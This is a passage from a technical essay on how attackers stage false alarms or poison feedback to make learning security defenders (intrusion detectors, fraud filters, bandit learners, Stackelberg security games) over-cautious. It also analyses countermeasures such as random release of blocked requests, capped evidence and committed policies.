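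A limit on false positives doesn't catch an attacker who causes none. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) simulated an attacker who controlled one sensor in a water treatment plant and gradually changed its readings. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alert, yet it learned to accept most of the attacks tested. The attacker controlled every reading from the sensor, so a bound that depends on a small ν would not have protected the detector.

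### Can an attacker exploit the suspension?

Staged alarms can't move Kloft and Laskov's detector directly, because it never learns from requests that it flags. They might still trip the false positive limit. Kloft and Laskov's analysis expressly excludes such "red herring" attacks, in which an attacker sends junk to cause false alarms.

The success of such an attack depends on how the defender measures false positives. In the experiments, the rate was measured on a separate set of harmless requests that outsiders can't add to. A defender is vulnerable if it instead counts live alarms that analysts have dismissed. If it receives 10,000 legitimate requests an hour and normally flags 0.1% of them, it raises 10 false alarms an hour. An attacker who stages about 40 more would bring the rate to a limit of 0.5% and suspend learning.

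The suspended detector then goes out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study in which normal changes in a plant made a detector trained on older data useless. If users adopt a new program during the suspension, the detector flags it as abnormal and can't learn that it is normal. These unstaged false alarms may keep the rate above the limit after the attacker has stopped, so the suspension continues. The safeguard against manipulation would then have caused over-caution. No published experiment appears to have tested this sequence, but each step follows from how the rule works.

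The defender can avoid most of the problem by measuring false positives on stored traffic that it has checked. It needs to add recent examples regularly, or the measurement will miss new kinds of legitimate activity. It could also suspend only automatic learning, let staff approve updates, and set a deadline for reviewing the suspension.

Another option is to keep training a second copy of the detector that cannot block anything. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) examines when such a candidate should replace the detector in use. The paper's automatic alarms for changes in traffic were almost useless for this decision. Across 250 alarms, signal strength had a correlation of only 0.02 with how much better the candidate was. The paper also warns that an adversary who influences the traffic behind these alarms could steer which version the defender adopts. Comparing both versions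 on the same checked data is safer than switching to the candidate because an alarm went off.

Alarms for changes in traffic can also fail to go off. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can change in ways that common detection methods miss, so such an alarm shouldn't be the only thing that suspends learning.

### Countermeasures on the worked example

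A defender has to prevent both the immediate response to staged alarms and the lasting change in its estimates. In the ten-step example, just two alarms trigger the immediate response, so the defender could sensibly start by giving those two alarms less weight.

If both alerts come from the same file or connection, the second adds little information. If the defender ignores the step in which the second alert occurred, its belief is 0.9% instead of 12.6%, and it does not respond. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network detection rules that don't limit repeated alerts cause analysts significantly more unnecessary work, which is another reason to limit them. The drawback is that when a real intruder keeps setting off the same rule, those alerts also count only once.

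An attacker can get around this by setting off several different rules. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, studied systems that rank alerts by the other alerts on the same computer or user account. Two of their criteria are how many alerts have accumulated and how many different kinds there are. They reason that a faulty program may cause many alerts but usually of only one or a few kinds, while an attack with several stages causes more variety. Combining five such criteria ranked a true alert above a false one 92% of the time on average over eight datasets, compared with 72% for severity alone. However, the false alerts came from ordinary activity, and an attacker who stages alarms can produce variety on purpose. Ranking alerts higher as they accumulate also makes repeating staged alarms more effective.

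Capping the evidence from each source is harder to evade. In the example, the odds must grow 5.2-fold to reach the 5% threshold. If no source may multiply them by more than 5, a single source can raise the belief to at most 4.8%, however many alarms it sets off. Two sources together can still raise it to 20%. The sources need to be ones an attacker can't easily create or control together, such as detectors that observe different things. Roelofs (2024) reports that a model combining detectors in a company with more than 50,000 employees found all 592 attacks with only two false positives. That test didn't include staged alarms either.

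The cap works only if μ stays low. If μ rises to 2%, the same cap lets one source raise the belief to 9%, which is enough to make the defender respond. A cap also delays the response to an intruder whom only one detector picks up.

The defender can also treat staging as a possible explanation for alerts. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to an intruder, 4% to someone outside who is staging alarms, and 95% to neither. Suppose also that a stager causes alerts as often as an intruder does. After two alerts, the probability of an intruder is 8.6%, still above the threshold. But more alerts can never raise that probability above 20%, because they fit staging equally well and staging was four times as likely to begin with. If the C/L threshold for a drastic response, such as rebuilding the whole network, is 25%, alerts alone will never trigger that response.

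For milder responses, the defender needs evidence that distinguishes a real intruder from staged alerts. Suppose it can inspect the machine with a check that finds 80% of intruders and never reports one falsely. If the check finds nothing after three alerts, a defender that considers only "intruder" and "no intruder" still puts the probability of an intruder at 39% and responds. A defender that also considers staging puts it at 4.4% and does not respond, and further alerts cannot raise its estimate above 5%.

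With this protection, however, an intruder who escapes the check can set off any number of alerts without a response. The defender should therefore repeat the inspection by other methods, especially because attackers can interfere with checks. Zohrevand and Glässer describe attackers who forge a server's reply so that a detector concludes the attack has failed. Attackers may also stage alarms to prepare for a break-in, as happened at the gallery. A defender that suspects staging should therefore raise its estimate of the chance of a later intrusion and watch more closely, which is much less disruptive than shutting the machine down.

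None of these measures keeps the stored estimates accurate, so the defender should estimate the frequency of attacks and the noise separately. Only confirmed intrusions should raise μ, and q should come from machines known to be clean. Alarms identified as staged should count only towards a third estimate, of how often staging occurs. The labels don't have to be perfect. If investigators mistake a tenth of the 67 periods with staged alarms for real attacks, μ rises to about 1.7% instead of 7.7%, and the defender still needs two alerts. Unexplained alarms should stay out of all three estimates. Cases that the defender blocked need separate treatment, because it may never learn what they were.

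Updating μ slowly limits the damage from wrong labels. If μ can rise by at most a tenth of its current value each week, an attacker needs at least 22 weeks to push it from 1% to the point where one alert suffices. μ would rise just as slowly during a real wave of attacks, so staff need a way to override the limit when they have confirmed intrusions.

*ConfGuard* (2026) tested a limit of this kind on AI agents that schedule engine maintenance. The attacker causes false alarms by altering sensor readings so that healthy engines appear worn out. A monitor restricts how far each new prediction may move from the previous ones. This cut the success rate of a "universal" attack, which doesn't adapt to each reading, from 100% to 14%. An idealised attacker who planned every step to stay within the limit still caused false alarms in 64% of cases. But this attacker needed at least three or four steps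 to cause a false alarm, and the predictions moved steadily in one direction during those steps. A defender that limits its updates should therefore also look for an estimate that repeatedly moves about as far as the limit allows, and have someone examine the alarms behind it before it moves again.

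## Sampling what the defender has learned to block

One-sided feedback can keep a defender over-cautious long after the attacker who staged the alarms has gone.

### How five staged incidents can stop the learning

In an invented example, a defender screens one kind of request. As before, blocking a request loses 1 unit and letting an attack through loses 20, so the defender should block only if more than 5% of requests are attacks. It ignores individual alerts and uses only its estimate of the attack rate. It starts as if it had already seen 100 requests, called pseudo-observations, one of which was an attack. Its initial estimate is therefore 1%, which is also the true attack rate.

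An attacker now stages five incidents, and the defender records them as attacks. Its estimate rises to 6 in 105, or 5.7%, so it blocks every request. It then gets no more labels, so the estimate stays at 5.7%. The defender loses 1 unit per request by blocking, but would lose only 0.2 on average by letting requests through, so it loses an extra 0.8 units per request while this lasts.

If the attacker had staged only four incidents, the estimate would have risen to 4.8%, and the defender would have kept letting requests through. After another 100 requests, one of them a real attack, the estimate would have fallen to 2.9%. The fifth incident does far more damage than the first four because it stops the defender from learning.

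Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what has not. They therefore discover their mistake when an option looks better than it is, because they keep choosing it, but not when it looks worse than it is, because they avoid it. This biases them against risky and unfamiliar options. Learning more slowly reduces the bias but also makes people persist longer with options that really are bad.

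A defender doesn't have to block everything for this to happen. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains when a learner samples a bad-looking option less often instead of never. In one example, the option's true average payoff is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they don't. The learner's final estimate, the average of all its results, has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative for 58.7% of learners. The bias arises because ten further trials shrink an early average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, while one further trial shrinks an early average of −1 only to about −0.67.

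The same thing happens with attack rates. Suppose many defenders each let 20 requests through when the true attack rate is 1%. Those that see no attack let through another 100, and the others let through only 5 more. Across all the defenders, the estimated attack rate then averages 1.5%. Most are not over-cautious, since 82% see no attack among the first 20 requests. The other 18% raise the average because they greatly overestimate the rate and have little chance to correct it. An attacker can put any defender in this second group by staging incidents early.

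Denrell notes that the bias disappears as samples accumulate, but a defender that rarely lets anything through accumulates them slowly. More careful reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2025) models communities whose members see what earlier members chose. Once enough people have picked the worse option, even perfectly rational newcomers copy them until someone outside the community intervenes.

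### Releasing a few blocked requests

The defender in the example can recover by releasing a random 2% of the requests it would otherwise block. After 15 harmless releases, its estimate is 6 in 120, exactly 5%. The sixteenth brings it to 4.96%, and the defender starts letting requests through again. Reaching 16 releases at this rate takes about 800 requests.

Recovery may take longer, because there is a 15% chance that the 16 releases include a real attack, and one attack raises the number of releases needed to 36, or about 1,800 requests. The attacker can also prolong recovery by staging more incidents before the defender's next update. Staging ten incidents instead of five raises the estimate to 10%, and the defender then needs 111 harmless releases, or about 5,550 requests.

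Raising the release rate from 2% to 10% lets the defender recover sooner, after about 160 requests, and reduces the loss along the way from about 627 units to about 115. But a higher rate increases losses when the defender was right to block. If 10% of requests are attacks, the defender loses an average of 2 units per release, compared with 1 per block. Over 1,000 requests, the extra loss is 20 units at a 2% release rate and 100 units at a 10% rate. If only 1% of requests are attacks, releases add no loss, because the average loss from a release is smaller than the loss from the block it replaces.

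### What the theory of apple tasting guarantees

How many mistakes must a learner make if it sees labels only for what it lets through? Start with a learner that sees every label, and suppose it lets through at most *a* attacks and wrongly blocks at most *b* harmless requests. Helmbold and colleagues showed in 2000 how to convert it into one that copes with one-sided feedback. According to Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, the converted learner's expected number of mistakes over *T* requests is at most

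$$a + 2\sqrt{Tb}.$$

The square root comes from balancing two kinds of mistake. Suppose the learner releases a share *r* of the requests it would block. On average, it wrongly blocks about 1/*r* harmless requests before it releases one and corrects itself, and it needs at most *b* corrections. It also releases at most *rT* attacks. The total is therefore at most *b/r + rT*, which is smallest when *r* is √(*b/T*). With 10,000 requests and *b* = 4, the best release rate is 2%, and the learner makes up to 200 mistakes of each kind. With a million requests, the best rate is 0.2% and the total is up to 4,000, so the limit on mistakes falls from 4% of requests to 0.4%.

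This bound weights all mistakes equally. If letting an attack through does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the same calculation for 10,000 requests gives a release rate of about 0.45%. This is the rate for the worst case, in which every released request is an attack. A defender with good reason to think attacks are rare can release more.

Raman and colleagues also worked out how fast mistakes must accumulate when one of the rules available to the learner is exactly right. Depending on the set of rules, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows with √*T* or grows in proportion to *T*. For example, if exactly one kind of request is harmful, the learner can let everything through until the first attack, and it makes a single mistake. If exactly one kind is harmless, it has to keep releasing requests to find that kind, and its mistakes grow with √*T*. One-sided feedback is therefore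 much harder on a defender that blocks by default.

Devale and colleagues studied a learner that can see all the cases in advance and chooses the order in which to judge them. As the number of cases grows, the number of mistakes follows one of four patterns: it stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, grows roughly with its square root, or grows in proportion to it. A mail filter with a folder of quarantined messages could check the most informative ones first. A firewall has to judge each connection as it arrives, so the earlier results apply better to it. If no available rule is exactly right, choosing the order helps less, and the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

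All these guarantees assume that the labels the learner receives are correct. An adversary may choose difficult cases, but a staged incident labeled "attack" counts as an attack. A defender that learns to block everything like it therefore makes no mistake by the theory's definition.

*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) came closer to the problem by letting applicants alter their details to get accepted. One of its methods learns only from data that it can be sure nobody has altered. Another accepts everyone for a while, which gives applicants no reason to cheat, and learns from the results. Neither method is safe against staged alarms, because here the attacker wants the defender to block. A period of accepting everything would be an ideal time to stage incidents.

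### When the attacker spoils the samples

Random release works only if the released requests give accurate evidence, and an attacker can try to corrupt that evidence too. Suppose the defender in the example blocks 10,000 requests and releases 200 of them, about two of which are real attacks. Its estimate stays above 5% if ten or more of the 200 are recorded as attacks, so an attacker who can alter the recorded outcomes needs to change only about eight to keep the defender blocking.

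Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that this kind of interference can require little total change to the feedback a learner receives. A bandit learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. In one common version, the learner picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best average reward so far. The attacker wants it to settle on a particular inferior option, the target. The attacker leaves the target's own rewards unchanged and, whenever the learner tries another option, lowers that reward enough to keep the option's average below the target's.

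In a simulation with two options, the learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds when attacked, and in 6 rounds without the attack.

The attack is cheap because the attacker pays only when the learner explores. Let *K* be the number of options, ε*ₜ* the chance of exploring in round *t*, and Δ*ᵢ* the amount by which option *i* is really better than the target. Leaving out smaller terms for random noise, the rewards that the attacker has to remove add up to at most about

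$$\left(\sum_i \Delta_i\right)\frac{\sum_t \varepsilon_t}{K}.$$

In standard versions of this learner, the exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*, so the expected number of exploratory rounds grows only with the logarithm of time. With two options and a rate of 1/*t*, the learner tries the better option through exploration about 5 times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 7 times in the first million. If it instead always explores in 2% of rounds, it does so about 100 times and 10,000 times, and the attacker must keep spending resources for as long as the attack lasts.

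Constant exploration doesn't prevent the attack, because the learner still picks the target whenever it isn't exploring. But when the attacker stops, the learner recovers much faster than one that explores less over time. If the defender in the earlier example released blocked requests at a rate of 1/*t* and got stuck after 10,000 requests, it would need about 89 billion more requests to collect its 16 harmless releases. A falling release rate is a poor choice for a defender that someone may mislead later, though it makes sense when the only aim is to learn a fixed fact efficiently.

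The attacker in this model is more powerful than someone who stages alarms. It sees every choice and reward, and can change any reward by any amount before the learner receives it. Someone staging alarms from outside can add hostile-looking requests but can't turn another user's harmless request into an attack, and may not know which requests the defender released. Jun and colleagues were instead concerned with attacks on the systems that match each reward to the choice that produced it and pass the data on for training. An intruder or insider with access to a defender's outcome records could have nearly as much power as the attacker in the model, so those records need as much protection as the training data.

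Limiting the size of each change is not enough. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) studies learners built to cope with rewards chosen by an adversary. An attacker that had to keep every reward within the normal range, and didn't know which algorithm the learner used, could still make the learner choose the attacker's target option in nearly all rounds. The total change to the rewards grew more slowly than the number of rounds. The learners' performance guarantees still held, but only for the falsified rewards. The attack required less total change against learners with better guarantees, because these are quicker to abandon options that look bad.

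### Keeping the samples honest

Secrecy helps against an attacker who can only send requests. If nobody outside can predict which 2% of blocked requests the defender will release, the attacker needs about 400 attempts instead of eight to get eight staged incidents into the sample, and would have to supply about 4% of all traffic.

However, secrecy stops helping once the defender recovers. When its estimate is 4.96%, the defender lets everything through, and the attacker can see this. One staged incident is then certain to be counted and raises the estimate to 5.7%, so the defender blocks everything again until it has another 19 harmless releases, which takes about 950 requests.

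To avoid this, the defender can estimate the attack rate only from the random 2% sample, even when it is letting everything through. Each staged incident then has a 2% chance of counting, whatever the defender is doing. This also removes the bias that Denrell described, because the sample no longer shrinks when the defender becomes pessimistic. Like the limit on weekly updates, however, it makes the defender slower to react to a real wave of attacks.

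The defender should draw once per session or account, not once per attempt. With a 2% chance per attempt, someone who tries ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one request through.

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) summarises work on bandit learners that tolerate some corrupted rewards. A method by Lykouris and colleagues uses wider margins of error before it gives up on an option, but its losses grow in proportion to the amount of corruption. Gupta and colleagues reduced these losses by taking care not to discard a good option too early. Such methods suit a short burst, like the five staged incidents in the example. They offer little protection against an attacker who supplies 4% of traffic indefinitely, because the corruption, and with it the loss they allow, grows as fast as the traffic.

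The method of Lykouris and colleagues also relies on a form of secrecy because, as Jun and colleagues point out, it assumes the attacker must prepare the changes for every option before the learner chooses. That assumption fails if the attacker can find out which requests the defender has released and then alter their outcomes. Wang and colleagues also cite a result that several ordinary bandit learners are robust when the attacker can only raise rewards. Staged alarms instead lower the apparent reward for letting requests through.

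Wang and colleagues propose a test for tampering. The learner tracks each option's average reward, with a margin of error that shrinks as results accumulate. If no single true value falls within all of an option's margins so far, the learner concludes that someone has interfered. The test catches the attack by Jun and colleagues fairly reliably when the better option is much better than the target. But Wang and colleagues also found attacks that evade it, and whether these attacks succeed can depend on whether the first reward happened to be low. The test assumes that the distribution of untampered rewards never changes, so new but legitimate behaviour could trigger it. An attacker who stages incidents at a steady rate from the first day might not trigger it.

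Other defences depend on outcomes that the attacker can't tamper with. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, designed a learner that adjusts its defence as the attacker adapts. Its losses beyond those of the best fixed setting grow only roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. This guarantee requires the learner to see its true performance after every round, which a defender with one-sided feedback can't do.

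Human audits can supply some of it. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes that analysts check a random sample of the payments that a system would automatically approve or block. The system may act alone only where recent audits show a low enough error rate, and analysts decide the rest. A system without fresh evidence therefore loses permission to block automatically, whereas the defender in the example keeps blocking because it lacks such evidence. Deng also raises the measured error rate by an allowance that grows as the audits age, and proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about current errors without some assumption about how fast fraud changes.

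In tests on three public datasets, this procedure automated 67% to 84% of decisions, while analysts reviewed 24% to 46% of cases, including audits. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually added more work than they saved. The audits were simulated, so they always revealed the dataset's recorded label. A real analyst has to judge a payment that never went through, and a well-staged incident might fool the analyst as well as the software.

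The defender in the example recovered after only 16 releases because it also counted its earlier evidence, the 99 harmless pseudo-observations. A defender relying on releases alone would need 59 harmless ones in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of blocked requests are attacks. At a 2% release rate, that takes about 2,950 requests.

A defender's owner can also send it harmless test requests and count how many it blocks. Outsiders can't corrupt the labels, since the owner already knows each request is harmless. These tests can reveal that the defender blocks a kind of harmless activity, but they don't measure how common real attacks are, so they can't replace random release. The test requests also have to resemble what real users currently do.

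Releasing requests into isolation would make sampling less dangerous. For example, the defender could open a blocked file on a separate computer, or run a blocked request against a copy of the service that holds no real data. If isolation reduced the loss from a released attack from 20 units to 2, the defender could release ten times as many requests for the same expected damage. However, some outcomes never appear in isolation, such as a cardholder's complaint that a payment was made with a stolen card. A staged incident may also look as hostile in isolation as it does in the live system. No published experiment appears to have tested whether isolated release can undo over-caution caused by staged alarms.

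### How payment companies sample blocked transactions

This practice is best documented in payment-fraud screening. Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe randomly allows some payments that its fraud model would block. If a cardholder later disputes one of these payments as fraudulent, Stripe learns that the model was right. Otherwise, the model was probably wrong.

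Manapat illustrated the method with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score high enough to block, and the company releases 5% of them at random. Of the 5,000 released, 1,000 turn out to be legitimate. Each released payment represents 20 of the high-scoring ones, so about 20,000 of those are legitimate. The company also gives each released payment a weight of 20 when it trains the next model. Without this correction, the new model learns from data in which the old one has already removed most of the obvious fraud.

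Stripe's version releases a larger share of the payments that score just above the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. Manapat suggests treating this as a budget, for example $10,000 a month of fraud that the company knowingly accepts to test its model. Stripe also had to consider releasing or blocking whole payment sessions, because repeated attempts by one fraudster are not independent evidence.

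This saves money when high scores are reliable, but staged alarms can give harmless activity high scores too. The defender would then sample least where it is most wrong. At one release in 10,000, collecting 16 harmless releases would take 160,000 requests instead of 800. A designer who expects staged alarms should set a minimum release rate, even for the highest scores. A minimum rate would also make the estimates more stable. Manapat reports that a single released payment with a weight of 10,000 could make Stripe's performance figures jump, and a single staged one could do the same.

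Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com (2021) note in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that automatic blocking hides the labels a company needs to set its thresholds. They suggest a simpler arrangement, which is to use a control group or another source of unbiased data. Insurers have a similar problem, because they learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach an insurer the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes selecting claims at random, with each claim's chance of being chosen proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. The same advice applies to analysts who review a defender's blocked cases.

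eBay researchers tried to do without releases. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, had 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. They used a newer model's risk scores to infer which of the blocked payments were probably fraudulent, and trained on both groups. When set to catch 80% of fraud by value, the resulting system was right about 55% of the money it blocked, compared with 47% for eBay's existing model.

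But the inference adds no new evidence about the blocked payments, and Qu and colleagues warn against treating its results as true labels. Their instructions to the language model that designed the training reward describe customers returning after a long absence as "historically over-blocked". If the newer model has learned the old model's bias against them, its scores will agree with the earlier blocks. Comparing two models that have both learned from staged alarms wouldn't reveal the error either, but the outcomes of a few hundred randomly released payments could.

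## Choosing a strategy against an attacker who misleads on purpose

An attacker can mislead a defender even when every label is correct and nobody has tampered with the samples, by choosing real attacks that give the defender a false idea of what the attacker wants. Game theorists have studied this deception in detail and proved what its consequences are.

### The security game

In a security game, a defender has too few guards to protect every target, so it sets a probability of guarding each one and draws each day's assignment at random. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn the probabilities, but not the day's assignment, before attacking one target. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports that Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air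 Marshal Service, among others, use scheduling systems built on such models.

If a guard covers a target with probability *c*, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is

$$(1-c)\,r + c\,p,$$

where *r* is the attacker's payoff from a successful attack and *p* the payoff from a failed one. The defender has its own payoffs for each target, which need not mirror the attacker's. The best coverage depends on both, and the defender usually doesn't know the attacker's. Researchers have therefore designed algorithms that try out different coverages, watch which target the attacker chooses each time, and work out the attacker's preferences.

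Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. A successful attack on either target gives the defender a payoff of −1. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A and 1 from a success at B. A failed attack gives both sides 0. The defender's best strategy is to cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 3/4 at either target. They assume that the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour, since the defender could make A more attractive by covering it slightly less. The attacker therefore chooses A, and the defender's expected payoff is −1/4.

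Now suppose the attacker behaves throughout as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that both targets are equally attractive and covers each with probability 1/2. An attacker who valued them equally would be willing to attack either, so this attacker can choose A without revealing the pretence. The attacker's expected payoff doubles to 3/2, and the defender's falls to −1/2.

### Why the deception leads to maximin

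Covering both targets equally is the defender's maximin strategy in this game. Any other coverage leaves one target guarded less than half the time, and the defender's expected loss from an attack there would be more than 1/2. Gan and colleagues proved that if the attacker can imitate anyone who prefers success to failure, some optimal deception always leads the defender to a maximin strategy.

The proof first shows that the attacker can get the defender there. An attacker who pretends to gain exactly what the defender loses makes the game look zero-sum, and in a zero-sum game a maximin strategy is the defender's best commitment. (One special case needs a slightly different pretence.)

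It then shows that no other lie works better. One maximin strategy gives each target only the coverage needed to keep the defender's payoff there at or above the maximin level. The attacker could gain more than this strategy allows only by attacking a target with even less coverage, which would leave the defender below its maximin payoff. But a defender that plays its best strategy never accepts an expected payoff below that level, whatever it believes about the attacker, because it could switch to maximin and do better.

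The theorem doesn't rule out other optimal deceptions that lead to different strategies, but there are none if the maximin strategy is fully mixed, meaning that it covers every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Pretending that the game is zero-sum is then always among the best lies. Gan and colleagues consider full mixing a mild condition, because few targets are worthless and guards are usually too scarce to protect any target all the time. The defender therefore gains little by ruling out only far-fetched kinds of attacker. To gain more, it would have to rule out an attacker who simply wants to do as much damage as possible.

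This is induced pessimism in an exact sense, because the defender wrongly believes it faces the worst possible opponent and chooses the best strategy against that opponent. This is its maximin strategy, which it could have calculated from its own payoffs without observing a single attack, so it ends up where it would have been had it learned nothing. In the simulation by Galinkin and colleagues, the defender became pessimistic because of the training attacker the designers chose, whereas here the attacker causes the pessimism. The records remain accurate, unlike when an attacker corrupts rewards, so checking them for tampering would reveal nothing.

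### From chosen targets to staged alarms

The theorem doesn't directly show that staged alarms cause over-caution. In the security game, every attack is real, and the attacker misleads the defender by its choice of target. A maximin defender also doesn't necessarily respond more often. In the example, the guard is always on duty, and the deception only moves some of the protection from A to B.

The model also ignores both sides' losses while the defender is learning, so the attacker loses nothing by lying. In practice, the attacker has to give up some gains to mislead the defender. For example, if the defender tries covering A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, attacking A gains the attacker 1.2 on average and attacking B only 0.6. An attacker who valued both equally would choose B, so one pretending to value them equally must also choose B and forgo 0.6. The successful lie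 later gains the attacker an extra 0.75 per attack, which outweighs the earlier loss if the game goes on long enough.

Finally, the model assumes that the attacker never drops the pretence. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker might gain even more by dropping it once the defender has settled on a strategy, but they leave this out because it would alert the defender and complicate the analysis.

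A more general result is closer to the alarm problem. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) studied games with any payoffs, in which a leader commits first and learns about a follower who can feign any preferences. They proved that the follower can bring about an outcome exactly when it gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and that the follower can compute the best lie efficiently. No deception of this kind can therefore push the leader below its maximin payoff, though in these more general games the follower's best lie may leave the leader with more.

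To apply this to alarms, suppose that every alarm comes from either a break-in or a staging. As before, the defender loses 1 by responding and 20 by leaving a break-in unanswered. The saboteur gains 1 from each response and cares about nothing else, while a real break-in would mean a loss of 2 in effort and risk. A defender that knew this would never respond, because the saboteur has no reason to break in. But the defender's maximin strategy is still to respond every time. If it does so and the saboteur only stages alarms, the defender gets exactly its maximin payoff, a loss of 1 per alarm. By the theorem of Birmpas and colleagues, the saboteur can therefore bring about this outcome.

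To do so, the saboteur has to act like a determined intruder while the defender is learning, and break in whenever there is any chance that nobody will respond. Once the defender responds every time, the saboteur only needs to stage alarms. The defender is then too cautious, because it answers every alarm from someone who would never break in for gain. But the saboteur teaches this caution with real break-ins, or with staged ones that the defender mistakes for real.

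Deception can also leave both sides better off. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to value cooperation. The leader then cooperates, and each side loses 1 instead of 2. Deception by an attacker who stages alarms to disrupt a service is unlikely to benefit the defender.

### Committing to a policy in advance

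The lie works because the defender automatically plays whatever strategy looks best given what it has learned. Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule for what to play after each conclusion it might reach. The attacker is supposed to know the policy and see that lying won't help.

In the two-target example, a defender that concludes the targets are equally attractive could cover A with probability 0.5 but B with only 0.49. An attacker who really valued both at 1 would then prefer B, where the expected payoff is 0.51 instead of 0.50. The deceptive attacker must therefore attack B to keep up the pretence, and gets less than it would have by acting honestly.

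| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage of A and B | Target attacked | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.75, 0.25 | A | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Feigns equal interest, no policy | 0.5, 0.5 | A | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feigns equal interest, policy in force | 0.5, 0.49 | B | −0.51 | 0.51 |

Gan, Guo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a defender that reduces B's coverage by 0.01 whatever it learns. This would stop the attacker from feigning equal interest, but it would hurt the defender when the attacker is truthful. Coverage would then be 0.75 for A and 0.24 for B, and the attacker would switch to B because attacking it would yield 0.76, compared with 0.75 for A. The defender's payoff would be −0.76, which is worse than being deceived. The defender should make the cut only when it concludes that the attacker values both targets equally.

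Under even coverage, the defender loses the same amount whichever target is attacked, so it can use the cut to steer the attacker to B while losing almost nothing extra. If the attacker does value both targets equally, the defender's payoff is −0.51 instead of −0.5.

Smaller lies are harder to deter. Suppose some attackers value A at 2. The best coverage against them is 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, which gives the defender −1/3. An attacker who values A at 3 can imitate them, attack A and get 1, which is more than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. Steering the attack to B would remove this gain, but it would double the defender's loss to 2/3 whenever the attacker does value A at 2. The defender may do better to keep coverage of A at 2/3 even when it learns that the attacker values A at 3, since that attacker then gets 1 whether or not it lies.

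Gan and colleagues score such compromises by their efficiency. They first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. Then, for each possible attacker, they divide the defender's actual payoff by what it would get if that attacker were truthful. A policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. They rejected the more obvious measure, the defender's payoff against the worst attacker. No policy can beat the maximin payoff against a truly zero-sum opponent, so ignoring deception would score as well as any remedy on that measure.

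If we add 1 to the defender's payoffs in the example, a policy that ignores deception scores 67%. When the attacker can value A only at 3 or 1, the cut raises the score to 98%. If we include the third kind of attacker, no policy can score above 89%.

When the defender can list all the possible kinds of attacker, an algorithm by Gan and colleagues finds the most efficient policy. It sets a required score and ranks the attackers, starting with those against whom the defender would do best if they were truthful. For each attacker in turn, it finds the lowest coverage that meets the required score without giving any higher-ranked attacker a reason to imitate this one. If this works for the whole list, the algorithm tries a higher score; otherwise, it tries a lower one. Under the resulting policy, no attacker on the list can gain by lying. With 500 targets and 5,000 kinds of attacker, the calculation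 took about eight minutes, not counting the time to compute the ordinary best strategies it needs as input.

Outside security games, finding the best policy is much harder. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that if P differs from NP, as computer scientists conjecture, no efficient method can even closely approximate the best policy in general Stackelberg games. The problem becomes manageable if the defender may randomize among several strategies after each conclusion, and if the policy must make honesty the attacker's best choice.

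Their example shows how much a good policy can recover. A ranger protects two areas from a poacher, who is equally likely to be either of two kinds, with preferences that depend on black-market prices. One kind gains by imitating the other. The ranger's average payoff is 0 if the ranger ignores this or plays one fixed strategy against both kinds. A policy that settles one tie against the ranger raises the average to 0.2475, close to the 0.25 the ranger would get if poachers were truthful.

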